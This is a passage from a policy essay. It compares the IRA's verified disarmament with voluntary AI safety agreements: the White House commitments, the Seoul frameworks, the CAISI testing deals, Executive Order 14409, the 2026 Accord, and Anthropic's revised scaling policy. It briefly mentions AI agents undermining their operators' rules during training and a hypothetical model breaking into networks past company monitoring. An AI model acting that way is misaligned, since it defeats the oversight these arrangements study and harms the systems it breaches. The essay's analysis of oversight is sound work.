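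*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether a guarantee has to be forceful. El Salvador is a hard case for Walter on this point, since its war ended in 1992 with a few hundred United Nations observers present, who could not have stopped either army. *Committing to Peace* leaves some room for such cases, because it refers to third-party "enforcement or verification". But enforcement and verification are very different, and Northern Ireland shows how much trouble an outsider can have when it offers only verification.

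### Northern Ireland's secret disarmament

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought for about three decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. It declared a ceasefire in 1994. Unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, refused to negotiate or share power with the IRA's political ally, Sinn Féin, while the IRA kept its weapons, and republicans refused to disarm before negotiations. PBS (2001) reproduced an outside estimate that the arsenal included about 3 tons of Semtex explosive, 40 rocket launchers and 600 bomb detonators.

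The British and Irish governments asked three foreigners, led by the former US senator George Mitchell, how to resolve the dispute over disarming Northern Ireland's armed groups. The International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996) concluded that the groups would not give up any weapons before talks and proposed that they disarm in steps while the talks went on. An independent commission would verify the destruction of the weapons, though the groups could destroy them themselves. The process was to suggest "neither victory nor defeat". In exchange for the weapons, the governments would not prosecute anyone for possessing them and would give up any evidence of past crimes that police forensic tests might have found on them.

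The British and Irish governments set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) in September 1997. Its eventual members were the Canadian general John de Chastelain, the Finnish brigadier Tauno Nieminen and the American diplomat Andrew Sens. The commission had no troops and no power to search.

Timing caused the first breakdown. According to the Peace Accords Matrix, Mitchell proposed in 1999 that the new power-sharing government start work and that the armed groups appoint representatives to the commission later the same day. Both steps happened on 2 December. But appointing a representative required very little of the IRA, and it did not disarm. In February 2000 the British government suspended the new institutions.

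The IRA then let two outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps. They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had chaired the assembly that wrote South Africa's constitution. After the first visit in June 2000, they wrote in *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2000) that nobody could use the weapons "without our detection". In May 2001, they found no tampering. The IRA could still have taken the weapons back, though not secretly. The inspections also covered only "a number of" dumps, so they could not show what was in the others. David Trimble, leader of the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP), called the inspections a confidence-building measure and asked for a timetable for permanent disarmament (The Irish Times, *Inspections of dumps are not final answer says Trimble*).

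The first act of disarmament came in October 2001. In IICD's *Statement by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2001), the commission announced that the IRA had put "a quantity of arms" completely beyond use, but declined to give details because they would not help the process. Two unionist parties met the commissioners that week and published notes of the meetings. UUP (2001) records de Chastelain explaining that the three commissioners had handled and counted the weapons and weighed the explosives. DUP (2001), the note of the more hardline Democratic Unionist Party, records that he would not identify the place, the method or the number of weapons. When asked how long the event had lasted, he said "more than one minute, but less than 12 hours."

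Trimble accepted this and went back into government with Sinn Féin. The DUP thought he was mad to do so on the basis of an "unspecified event". Trimble and the DUP had almost the same evidence and differed mainly in how far they were willing to trust the commission. De Chastelain told the DUP that even one gun, one bullet and one ounce of Semtex would have been significant, because the IRA's supporters had sworn never to give up any. He was probably right about the politics, but this didn't help people who wanted to know how many guns remained.

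The IRA carried out a second act of decommissioning in April 2002. Before the third, in October 2003, the parties agreed on a sequence of seven steps for the day, starting with the announcement of an election and ending with a joint statement by the two governments (IRA, 2003). The IRA destroyed its largest quantity of weapons so far. De Chastelain, bound by a promise of confidentiality, could tell the public only that they included light, medium and heavy arms and that the quantity was considerably larger than before. Trimble was supposed to respond with a statement supporting the restoration of the government, but he refused.

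His *Statement on decommissioning* (2003) concedes that there "possibly may have been" substantial acts of disarmament, but complains that the commission's report was nowhere near transparent enough. The IRA replied that it had kept its word and others had not. Both had a case, because the sequence fixed the order of the steps, but the two sides either never agreed or never clearly wrote down what the commission would reveal. A staged agreement can therefore fail even when the first party does what it promised, if the second party's step depends on evidence that nobody has promised to supply.

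After the DUP became the largest unionist party, its leader, Ian Paisley, demanded photographs of the IRA's decommissioning. *Statement by Ian Paisley* (2004) described a wider agreement in which only the method of decommissioning remained unsettled. The IRA refused, and the deal collapsed. The Los Angeles Times (2004) explained that republicans saw photographs as a sign of surrender, especially after Paisley said that the IRA deserved to wear "sackcloth and ashes". More visible proof would have humiliated the IRA, so its refusal did not show that it meant to keep weapons. Photographs could not have settled the matter in any case, as The Irish Times' *Photo evidence can never prove full decommissioning* pointed out. They can show that particular weapons were destroyed, but not that no others remain.

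In July 2005 the IRA ended its campaign, and in September it gave up what it described as all its remaining arms. The Irish Times' *IICD report* contains the commission's finding that these were "the totality of the IRA's arsenal". A Methodist minister, Harold Good, and a Catholic priest, Alec Reid, watched the destruction minute by minute. In *Joint Statement by Reverend Harold Good and Father Alec Reid*, Good and Reid (2005) said they were certain beyond any shadow of doubt that the IRA's arms had been decommissioned. Their testimony was strong evidence that the weapons the IRA brought were destroyed, but they were no better placed than anyone else to know whether it had kept others.

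The commission had to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether the IRA had given up all its weapons. In the *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), held in Ulster University's CAIN archive, de Chastelain gives several grounds for believing it had. The IRA said that it had delivered everything. Much of the ammunition was loose and mixed, as if members had collected it from many hiding places. Security forces had heard that IRA members were searching the country for weapons. The commission's inventory was also consistent with British and Irish estimates.

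That last check is weaker than it sounds because the estimates were ranges. If the range for rifles had been 800 to 1,200 (invented figures), a count of 850 would have fallen within it even though 350 might still be missing. Outsiders could not judge how wide the real ranges were because the security forces had given them in confidence. Paisley also learned that the estimates had been revised, but the commissioners would not tell him whether the numbers had gone up or down, according to *Statement by Ian Paisley* (2005). He doubted the witnesses too, because neither the government nor the commission had appointed them and they had arrived with the IRA.

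De Chastelain accepted at the press conference that the commission could not know for certain whether the IRA had given up all its weapons. Four months later, security sources in Northern Ireland told him that some IRA members had kept weapons, including handguns. According to the *Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, the commissioners consulted the Irish police, whose sources had produced no such intelligence, and asked the IRA, whose leaders questioned their commanders and denied the claim. The commission stood by its finding. The inquiry was sensible, but half of it relied on the IRA's own account.

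A separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, was less confident. According to The Irish Times' *IMC report on IRA and loyalist groups*, it had received reports of weapons and ammunition beyond what the IRA might have lost or individuals might have kept for protection, but could not specify the amount. It thought any such weapons would have stayed under local control against the leadership's orders. The evidence fits a huge and genuine disarmament with an unknown but probably small remainder. The doubts did not prevent a settlement, and power-sharing returned in May 2007 with Paisley at its head. By then people had had almost two years to see how the IRA behaved after disarming.

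The public never got the inventory, although de Chastelain had said in 2005 that the lists would become available eventually. When the commission finished its work, it did not give them even to the two governments that had created it. The US State Department holds the records. Paterson, in *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning*, explained in 2011 that the commissioners feared attacks on groups that had disarmed and did not want to discourage others from disarming. These reasons may be good, but without the records outsiders cannot check the commission's work.

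### What made a concession hard to reverse

A concession is binding if the party that made it cannot restore its old position without someone else's consent. Poland's Communists lost control of the outcome once people had voted. Myanmar's army could reverse its concessions at any time, as the constitution had made clear thirteen years before the coup. The IRA's disarmament was only partly binding. It could not get the destroyed weapons back, but de Chastelain pointed out that anyone with fertiliser and sugar could make a bomb. Similarly, an AI developer cannot take back a test report that officials have read, but it can stop sending reports about its next model.

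An outside judge helps most when it can rule against a party and still do its job afterwards. The Constitutional Court could reject a text without needing the assembly's goodwill. The IICD could have refused to certify an act of disarmament, but it needed the IRA's cooperation for the next one. De Chastelain later explained that this was why he had revealed so little in 2003. An agency that depends on a developer for access to its next model is in much the same position as the IICD.

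Dates and visibility also matter, in different ways. An election produces a public result on a known day. The IRA's acts of decommissioning had dates, but almost nobody could see them, so each one led to arguments about whether it was large enough to deserve a response. If secrecy is unavoidable, the parties can at least agree beforehand on what the verifier will publish and what finding will trigger the next step.

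### How far a company resembles an army

The comparison with AI developers has serious limits. The British state needed the IRA's consent to disarmament because it had failed for decades to find and seize the weapons. A developer has a registered office, bank accounts and employees who live under the state's law. A legislature can require it to disclose information, and a court can order it to hand over documents. When a government relies on a voluntary agreement with a company, it has usually chosen to do so, or lacks the votes for anything stronger.

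Disarmament can also end, and the commission can close once a group has destroyed its last weapon. A developer keeps training new models, so last year's complete disclosure reveals little about this year's models. The weaker party's fears differ too. A disarmed fighter may fear for his life, whereas a company that discloses a worrying result mainly fears delay, regulation, lawsuits or a leak to its competitors. The company might want something closer to Mitchell's bargain, which assured people that prosecutors could not use the weapons they brought in against them, but it would not need foreign troops for reassurance.

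The balance of strength could change, though, and the older cases may be most useful here. A government that comes to depend on a developer's systems for defence or administration will find it harder to threaten that developer. If officials expect this, they have a further reason to include inspection rights and name an independent judge in the first agreement, while they can still do without the company.

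## What developers have agreed with governments

No published agreement between the US government and an AI developer gives officials a standing right to inspect the company or names an independent judge. Developers hand over unreleased models under two US arrangements, but officials have not released the detailed terms of either, so those terms could include such provisions. The White House Accord, the arrangement with the fullest current wording, promises the government very little information.

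### The first promises, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and eight more joined in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats them as an earlier example of the approach behind this year's Accord.

The White House published the full list of commitments. The one that concerned governments most directly was a promise to "work toward information sharing" with them and with other companies on subjects such as dangerous capabilities. It set no deadline and no minimum amount of sharing, so a company could work toward it indefinitely. The promise to publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models was firmer, because anyone can check whether a report was published. But the promises about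 particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then available, which included GPT-4, and each company judged for itself whether a new model qualified.

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The list contained no procedure for leaving early, so a company that lost interest could stop following them. The administration that collected the promises left office in January 2025.

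In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This text is also public, and it committed each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework explains which risks the company considers intolerable and what it will do as a model approaches them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The companies set these thresholds themselves and can revise them, which weakens the promise.

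Governments got less. The companies would share details too sensitive for the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". An outsider could easily check in February 2025 whether a framework had appeared on a company's website, but could not check whether an official in Washington had received anything more. (How well the companies did on the parts that outsiders could check is the subject of the next section.)

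In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. These were the first US agreements to give a particular agency access to models. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. NIST announced the memoranda but did not publish them, so the public knew that the companies had promised access, but not for how many days, with which safeguards removed, or how much notice either side had to give before leaving.

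### CAISI's testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced new CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They allow CAISI to evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and carry out other research. NIST said the agreements build on previously announced partnerships, which the parties have renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The earlier partnerships are presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, though NIST did not name either company in the announcement.

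The announcement does not reproduce the text of any agreement, and there seems to be no public copy of one, so outsiders have to rely on NIST's description. That description mixes the agreements' terms with accounts of what developers have done in practice. The phrase "support testing in classified environments" probably describes a term, or something that follows from one. NIST also says that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but this describes past practice and leaves open whether a developer may refuse. A refusal would be a breach if the agreement obliges the developer to remove its safeguards on request, but if it only permits CAISI to ask, the developer can refuse even when the model is most alarming and still comply.

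Classified testing lets officials use secret knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons or unfixed software flaws, to build harder tests than a company could write on its own. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The drawback is that the public may never see the results. When no result is published, a reader can't tell whether a test found no problems, its results were kept secret, or no test took place.

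CAISI itself can see more, though it too could miss a model that a developer never mentioned. Its 40-odd completed evaluations show that it has real and fairly regular access, but not what share of models it has evaluated. They could cover nearly every important model of the period or only the ones that companies were happy to show.

NIST also says that it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. This could mean that CAISI may add a new kind of test without renegotiating, which would strengthen the agreements, or that most obligations depend on what the parties find reasonable at the time. The exit terms are equally unclear. The two sides have already rewritten the earlier arrangements once, after a change of administration, and nobody outside can compare the versions.

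CAISI has since changed its name again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a presidential order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISSI and two security agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through software tools, undermines its operator's rules during training or testing. One recommended step is to notify the government, but no developer has to sign the practices, so a company that didn't report such an incident would not be breaking a promise.

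### The review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a similar order in May. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order shortened the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, and quotes Politico's judgement that this was a victory for the industry.

The order itself is public, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary framework around it. The process would work roughly like this:

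1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
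4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order are a maximum, whereas in the invented promise from the first section they were a minimum. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October and to sell it to everyone on 1 December. If it gives officials access on 29 September, they get the model two days before the banks and utilities do, which is within "up to 30". The period ends when these partners get the model, not when the public does, so officials in this example would have first seen it about two months before the public. The order does not settle whether officials keep their access during those two months, so that is a question for the framework.

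The review covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into networks. Officials could still learn about that model through CAISI, but the order does not name CAISI and gives its parent, NIST, only a consulting role. When Axios' *AI+ Government* asked about this, a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer. It is therefore unclear from public documents whether a developer that has shown a model to CAISI must also show it to the NSA, or whether the two agencies share what they find.

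Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a new model released without review fell below it or the developer skipped the review. Officials may not know either if the developer never asked them. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another law firm's briefing, contrasts the secret threshold with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public. There are decent reasons for secrecy, since a published benchmark would let developers train for the test and might reveal which weaknesses worry the NSA most. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to accepting AI systems' outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

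Developers are also promised that government access will be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use is probably important to companies because the NSA collects foreign intelligence, and a developer might reasonably want to know that the agency will only test an unreleased model and not use it in its operations.

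These protections have two gaps. The order attaches them to the access in step 3, but the government may need to examine a model closely in step 2 to decide whether it is covered. Also, under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a separate contract. The framework may well fill both gaps, but the public can't see whether it does.

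Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, calculated the agencies' deadline as 1 August 2026. CBS News reported that month that the framework was complete, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The text was still unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The White House appears not to have released it by early December.

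A voluntary programme with secret rules is hard to assess even against those rules, because neither a developer nor its critics can publicly prove whether it complied. The secrecy could also suit both the government and the developer, since neither has to explain a compromise. That is speculation, and there may be a more ordinary explanation, such as officials not having managed to separate classified details from the rest.

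The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing one. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as authority for such a requirement, but they keep their powers under other laws, and Congress could still pass a licensing statute. Critics argue, for example in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the review already amounts to licensing in practice. Whether it does depends on what the government can do to a developer that refuses review.

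Formally, either side can easily end the arrangement. A developer can decline to submit its next model, and a president can revoke an executive order.

### The White House Accord and its four layers

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft, which has an agreement to let CAISI test its models, did not sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it but do not appear in the announcements of CAISI's testing agreements in 2024 or May 2026.

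This time the text is public. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, from a partisan outlet, quotes it at length from Trump's social network, Truth Social. Each company agreed to four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
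- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports.

The last item matters most to a government that wants information, because the internal team and the auditor report to the company's own directors. The quoted text doesn't require anyone to send a report to the White House, CAISI or the NSA, or to publish one. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring had missed a serious break-in by one of its models, the company would keep its word by telling the board committee and fixing the monitoring, even if it never told the government. The Accord therefore barely meets the first section's definition of a disclosure agreement, and is closer to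 a promise by companies to keep themselves informed.

That could still be quite useful. Executives sometimes don't know what their engineers know, and a director who receives a written warning from an auditor will find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards. A court or congressional committee could also later demand the internal report. But these benefits depend on how independent the auditor and directors are, and the company has a large say in both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a single testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and an audit at one developer may differ greatly from an audit at another.

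An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If it designs its monitoring to catch only large thefts of data, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works even if it misses small thefts.

Part of the promise may be easier for outsiders to check. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, which normally publish the charters of their board committees, so an investor could see whether a suitable committee exists. If a model breaks into another organisation's network, the victim may find out and say so. The company could still argue that it had the robust controls it promised and that they failed this once.

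The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring notes that this may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer that it agree to as little as possible at the meetings.

The text contains no penalty, and the quoted passages don't address withdrawal. It says that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws or regulations, and that each company is committed to them whether or not anyone requires it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He wrote in October, before the Accord had any dates.

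### The milestones of 3 December

Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Crowell & Moring. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group had formally adopted its charter by mid-October.

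On 3 December members of this task force met the companies and set dates for four central goals of the "nonbinding accord", according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). (The White House's list of participants has SpaceX where the Accord had xAI.) The terms below come from a Reuters report on the White House's statement, carried by CNA and by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

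| Date | Step | Verb in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" | agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | will aim |

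In ordinary English, "committed" is stronger than "agreed", and "will aim" is the weakest of the three. A company that aims to hold a board meeting by 31 January and holds it in March has arguably kept its word, even though the meeting is one of the easiest steps to carry out and to prove. The strongest verb, "committed", is used for the vaguest item, "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company could write these standards for itself, and the lower it sets the minimum, the easier the commitment is to keep.

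The difference between these verbs may not be meaningful. "Will aim" and "committed" appear in quotation marks as the White House's words, while "agreed" is outside them and may be the reporter's choice. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarises the same statement by saying that the companies "committed" both to the standards and to hiring an auditor. The White House may have chosen its verbs carefully after hard bargaining over each one, or someone may have wanted to avoid repeating a word. The wording could still matter if a company misses a date, because its lawyers will look at the verb first.

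The order of the dates is also a little odd, because companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to use. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works and perhaps comment on draft standards, but it is unlikely to finish a serious audit by the end of the month. The committee that meets to review compliance may therefore have little to go on besides management's own account.

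The description of the auditor's job has also changed. In the Accord, the auditor is "independent" and assesses whether controls work. In the December statement, as Reuters quotes it, the auditor is only "external" and monitors "model safety". Monitoring model safety sounds broader and more continuous than auditing controls, so the change could be an improvement. It could equally be a loose summary, and the Accord's wording presumably still applies.

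The dates still make it easier to hold companies to the Accord than it was in September. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and which one. The quoted terms don't require a company to name its auditor, let anyone read the contract or publish the findings, but people would notice a refusal to answer. Announcing a process for internal controls is the only step that a company must take publicly. None of the quoted steps requires a company to report anything to the government about a particular model.

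### Access for the UK AI Security Institute

The British arrangement began as a political promise. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading companies backed testing by public bodies before models are released. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, took on the testing.

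There is good evidence that the access has been real. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published reports on their joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reports show what kinds of test the institutes ran, which a count of evaluations would not. The British government has also published its 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These describe cooperation in general terms and are not contracts for the delivery of models. They don't specify how many days of testing the institute gets or which safeguards a developer must remove.

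The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so a developer can end its access by not offering the next one. The US government might also be able to block access that a developer is willing to give. Conner's question about whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments matters more to the UK than to most countries, because the companies whose models it most wants to test are largely American.

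### The three questions applied

The table below lists the answers to the three questions from the first section for each arrangement. "None stated" means that the text of the arrangement specifies no consequences, though there may still be some under other laws or in public opinion.

| Arrangement | Is the text public? | Is the promise specific? | Could an outsider see a breach? | Would a breach have consequences? |
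|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Mostly not; public reports on new models are the clearest item | Yes for missing reports, no for information owed to governments | None stated |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes on publishing a framework by February 2025; no on what governments receive | Yes for a missing framework, rarely for the rest | None stated |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | No, only announcements | Unknown | No; CAISI could see a late delivery but might miss an undeclared model | Unknown |
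| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The order is, the framework is not | Partly; up to 30 days' access, with a secret threshold | No, because outsiders don't know which models are covered | None stated in the order; unknown in the framework |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Yes | Partly; it names four layers but no test method or common auditor | Sometimes, for example if a company has no board committee | None stated |
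| Accord milestones, December 2026 | Yes, in a White House statement | Yes on dates, no on the content of the standards | Yes for the public announcement, otherwise only if companies answer questions | None in the quoted terms |
| UK AI Security Institute access | General memoranda are, detailed access terms are not | Not in the published texts | Rarely | None stated |

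## How far developers have kept voluntary promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the text of the 2023 White House commitments with what the companies later publicly reported doing. It covers the fifteen original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

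### Sixteen companies and thirty small promises

The eight commitments don't specify what would count as success, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 narrower promises, or indicators, such as reporting a model's limitations or having a programme to detect insiders who might steal weights. A company got one point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it was keeping the promise, and zero otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

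Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which is fairly low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children".

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 100% |
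| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 17% |
| Share information with government | 12.5% |

(The published paper also gives 22.9% for weight security, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes. The overall average varies between 52% and 54% across versions of the paper.)

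Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because their 2024 memoranda gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All sixteen companies belonged to the institute's consortium, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any of them used it to give officials non-public information.

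### What a score can and cannot show

These scores measure visible compliance. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets zero for weight security, the same as a company that leaves its weights unprotected. Withholding details may be sensible, because a full account of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more.

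A point can also be misleading. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies that make no images or audio got all four points for labelling AI-generated images and audio, which added 13 percentage points to their total scores.

OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges, repeats a whistleblower's account that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The score and the whistleblower's account could both be accurate. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically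 meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against about 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues think the companies' different businesses explain this gap better than the July group's two extra months. The White House first approached leading developers such as OpenAI and Google, and later added companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, for which promises about securing model weights made less sense. The July group had 17 months before the scoring date, the September group 15, and Apple, which signed later, only five. The promises also differed slightly. The July text covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Given these differences, the gap does not show that signing early made companies behave better.

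None of this shows what the companies would have done without the pledges. OpenAI would surely have described GPT-4's abilities anyway.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100, suggests that companies have not become steadily more open. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new companies and changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may not reflect any change in how companies behaved.

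### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to check on one point, because each signatory had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts sixteen original signatories, four later ones, and twelve companies with published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing when METR compiled it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

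Of the six companies that had published nothing, two, 01.AI and Minimax, were late signatories. The official list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained new names as late as 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline, so some companies may have had very little time to prepare a framework. Of the original sixteen signatories, ten had published a framework, two had published something partial, and four had published nothing.

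Even the ten did not all comply equally well. xAI met the February date with a draft and said a final version would follow within three months, but published it in August.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which summarises a model's abilities, limits and test results, and it added more detail later in April. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It had said in the spring that the March version was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability.

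Judged by the purpose of the commitments, the critics had a good case, because the public was already using the model. But the Seoul text commits companies to "public transparency" without setting a deadline for publishing test results after a release. Google could therefore delay its report by calling the release experimental, and nobody was responsible for judging whether that label was fair.

### A pledge that its author can rewrite

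Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and was a template for other companies' frameworks. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models were about to become more capable than its safeguards could handle, and would resume once the safeguards were adequate.

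Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out its goals for safety work, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if others carried on. It argued that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped in 2023.

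A pause that handed the lead to a careless rival could do harm, and a company that believed this would be wrong to pause just to look consistent. Critics reply that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition, which was foreseeable in 2023. Chris Painter of METR also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic did not breach the policy by changing it, because its board could always amend the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. The board did not need the trust's consent. Earlier versions also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

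A promise still has some value even if the company that made it can rewrite it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewriting a promise would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust. The company would do better to keep the promise if that meant a one-month delay costing $300 million, but to rewrite it if that meant a one-year pause costing $5 billion. Outsiders can therefore expect a company to keep a promise only when doing so costs less than rewriting it. Anthropic's record fits this pattern fairly well. In May 2025 it took on a real but affordable expense by applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure that the model required them. It removed its promise to pause, potentially the most expensive in the policy, before ever having to carry it out.

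Publishing the change also helped outsiders, because they knew they could no longer rely on the pledge. A notice period would have helped them more. If amendments took effect only after six months, or applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, the company would still be bound by the pledge for the model that officials were worried about.

### Responsible Care and the dirtier firms

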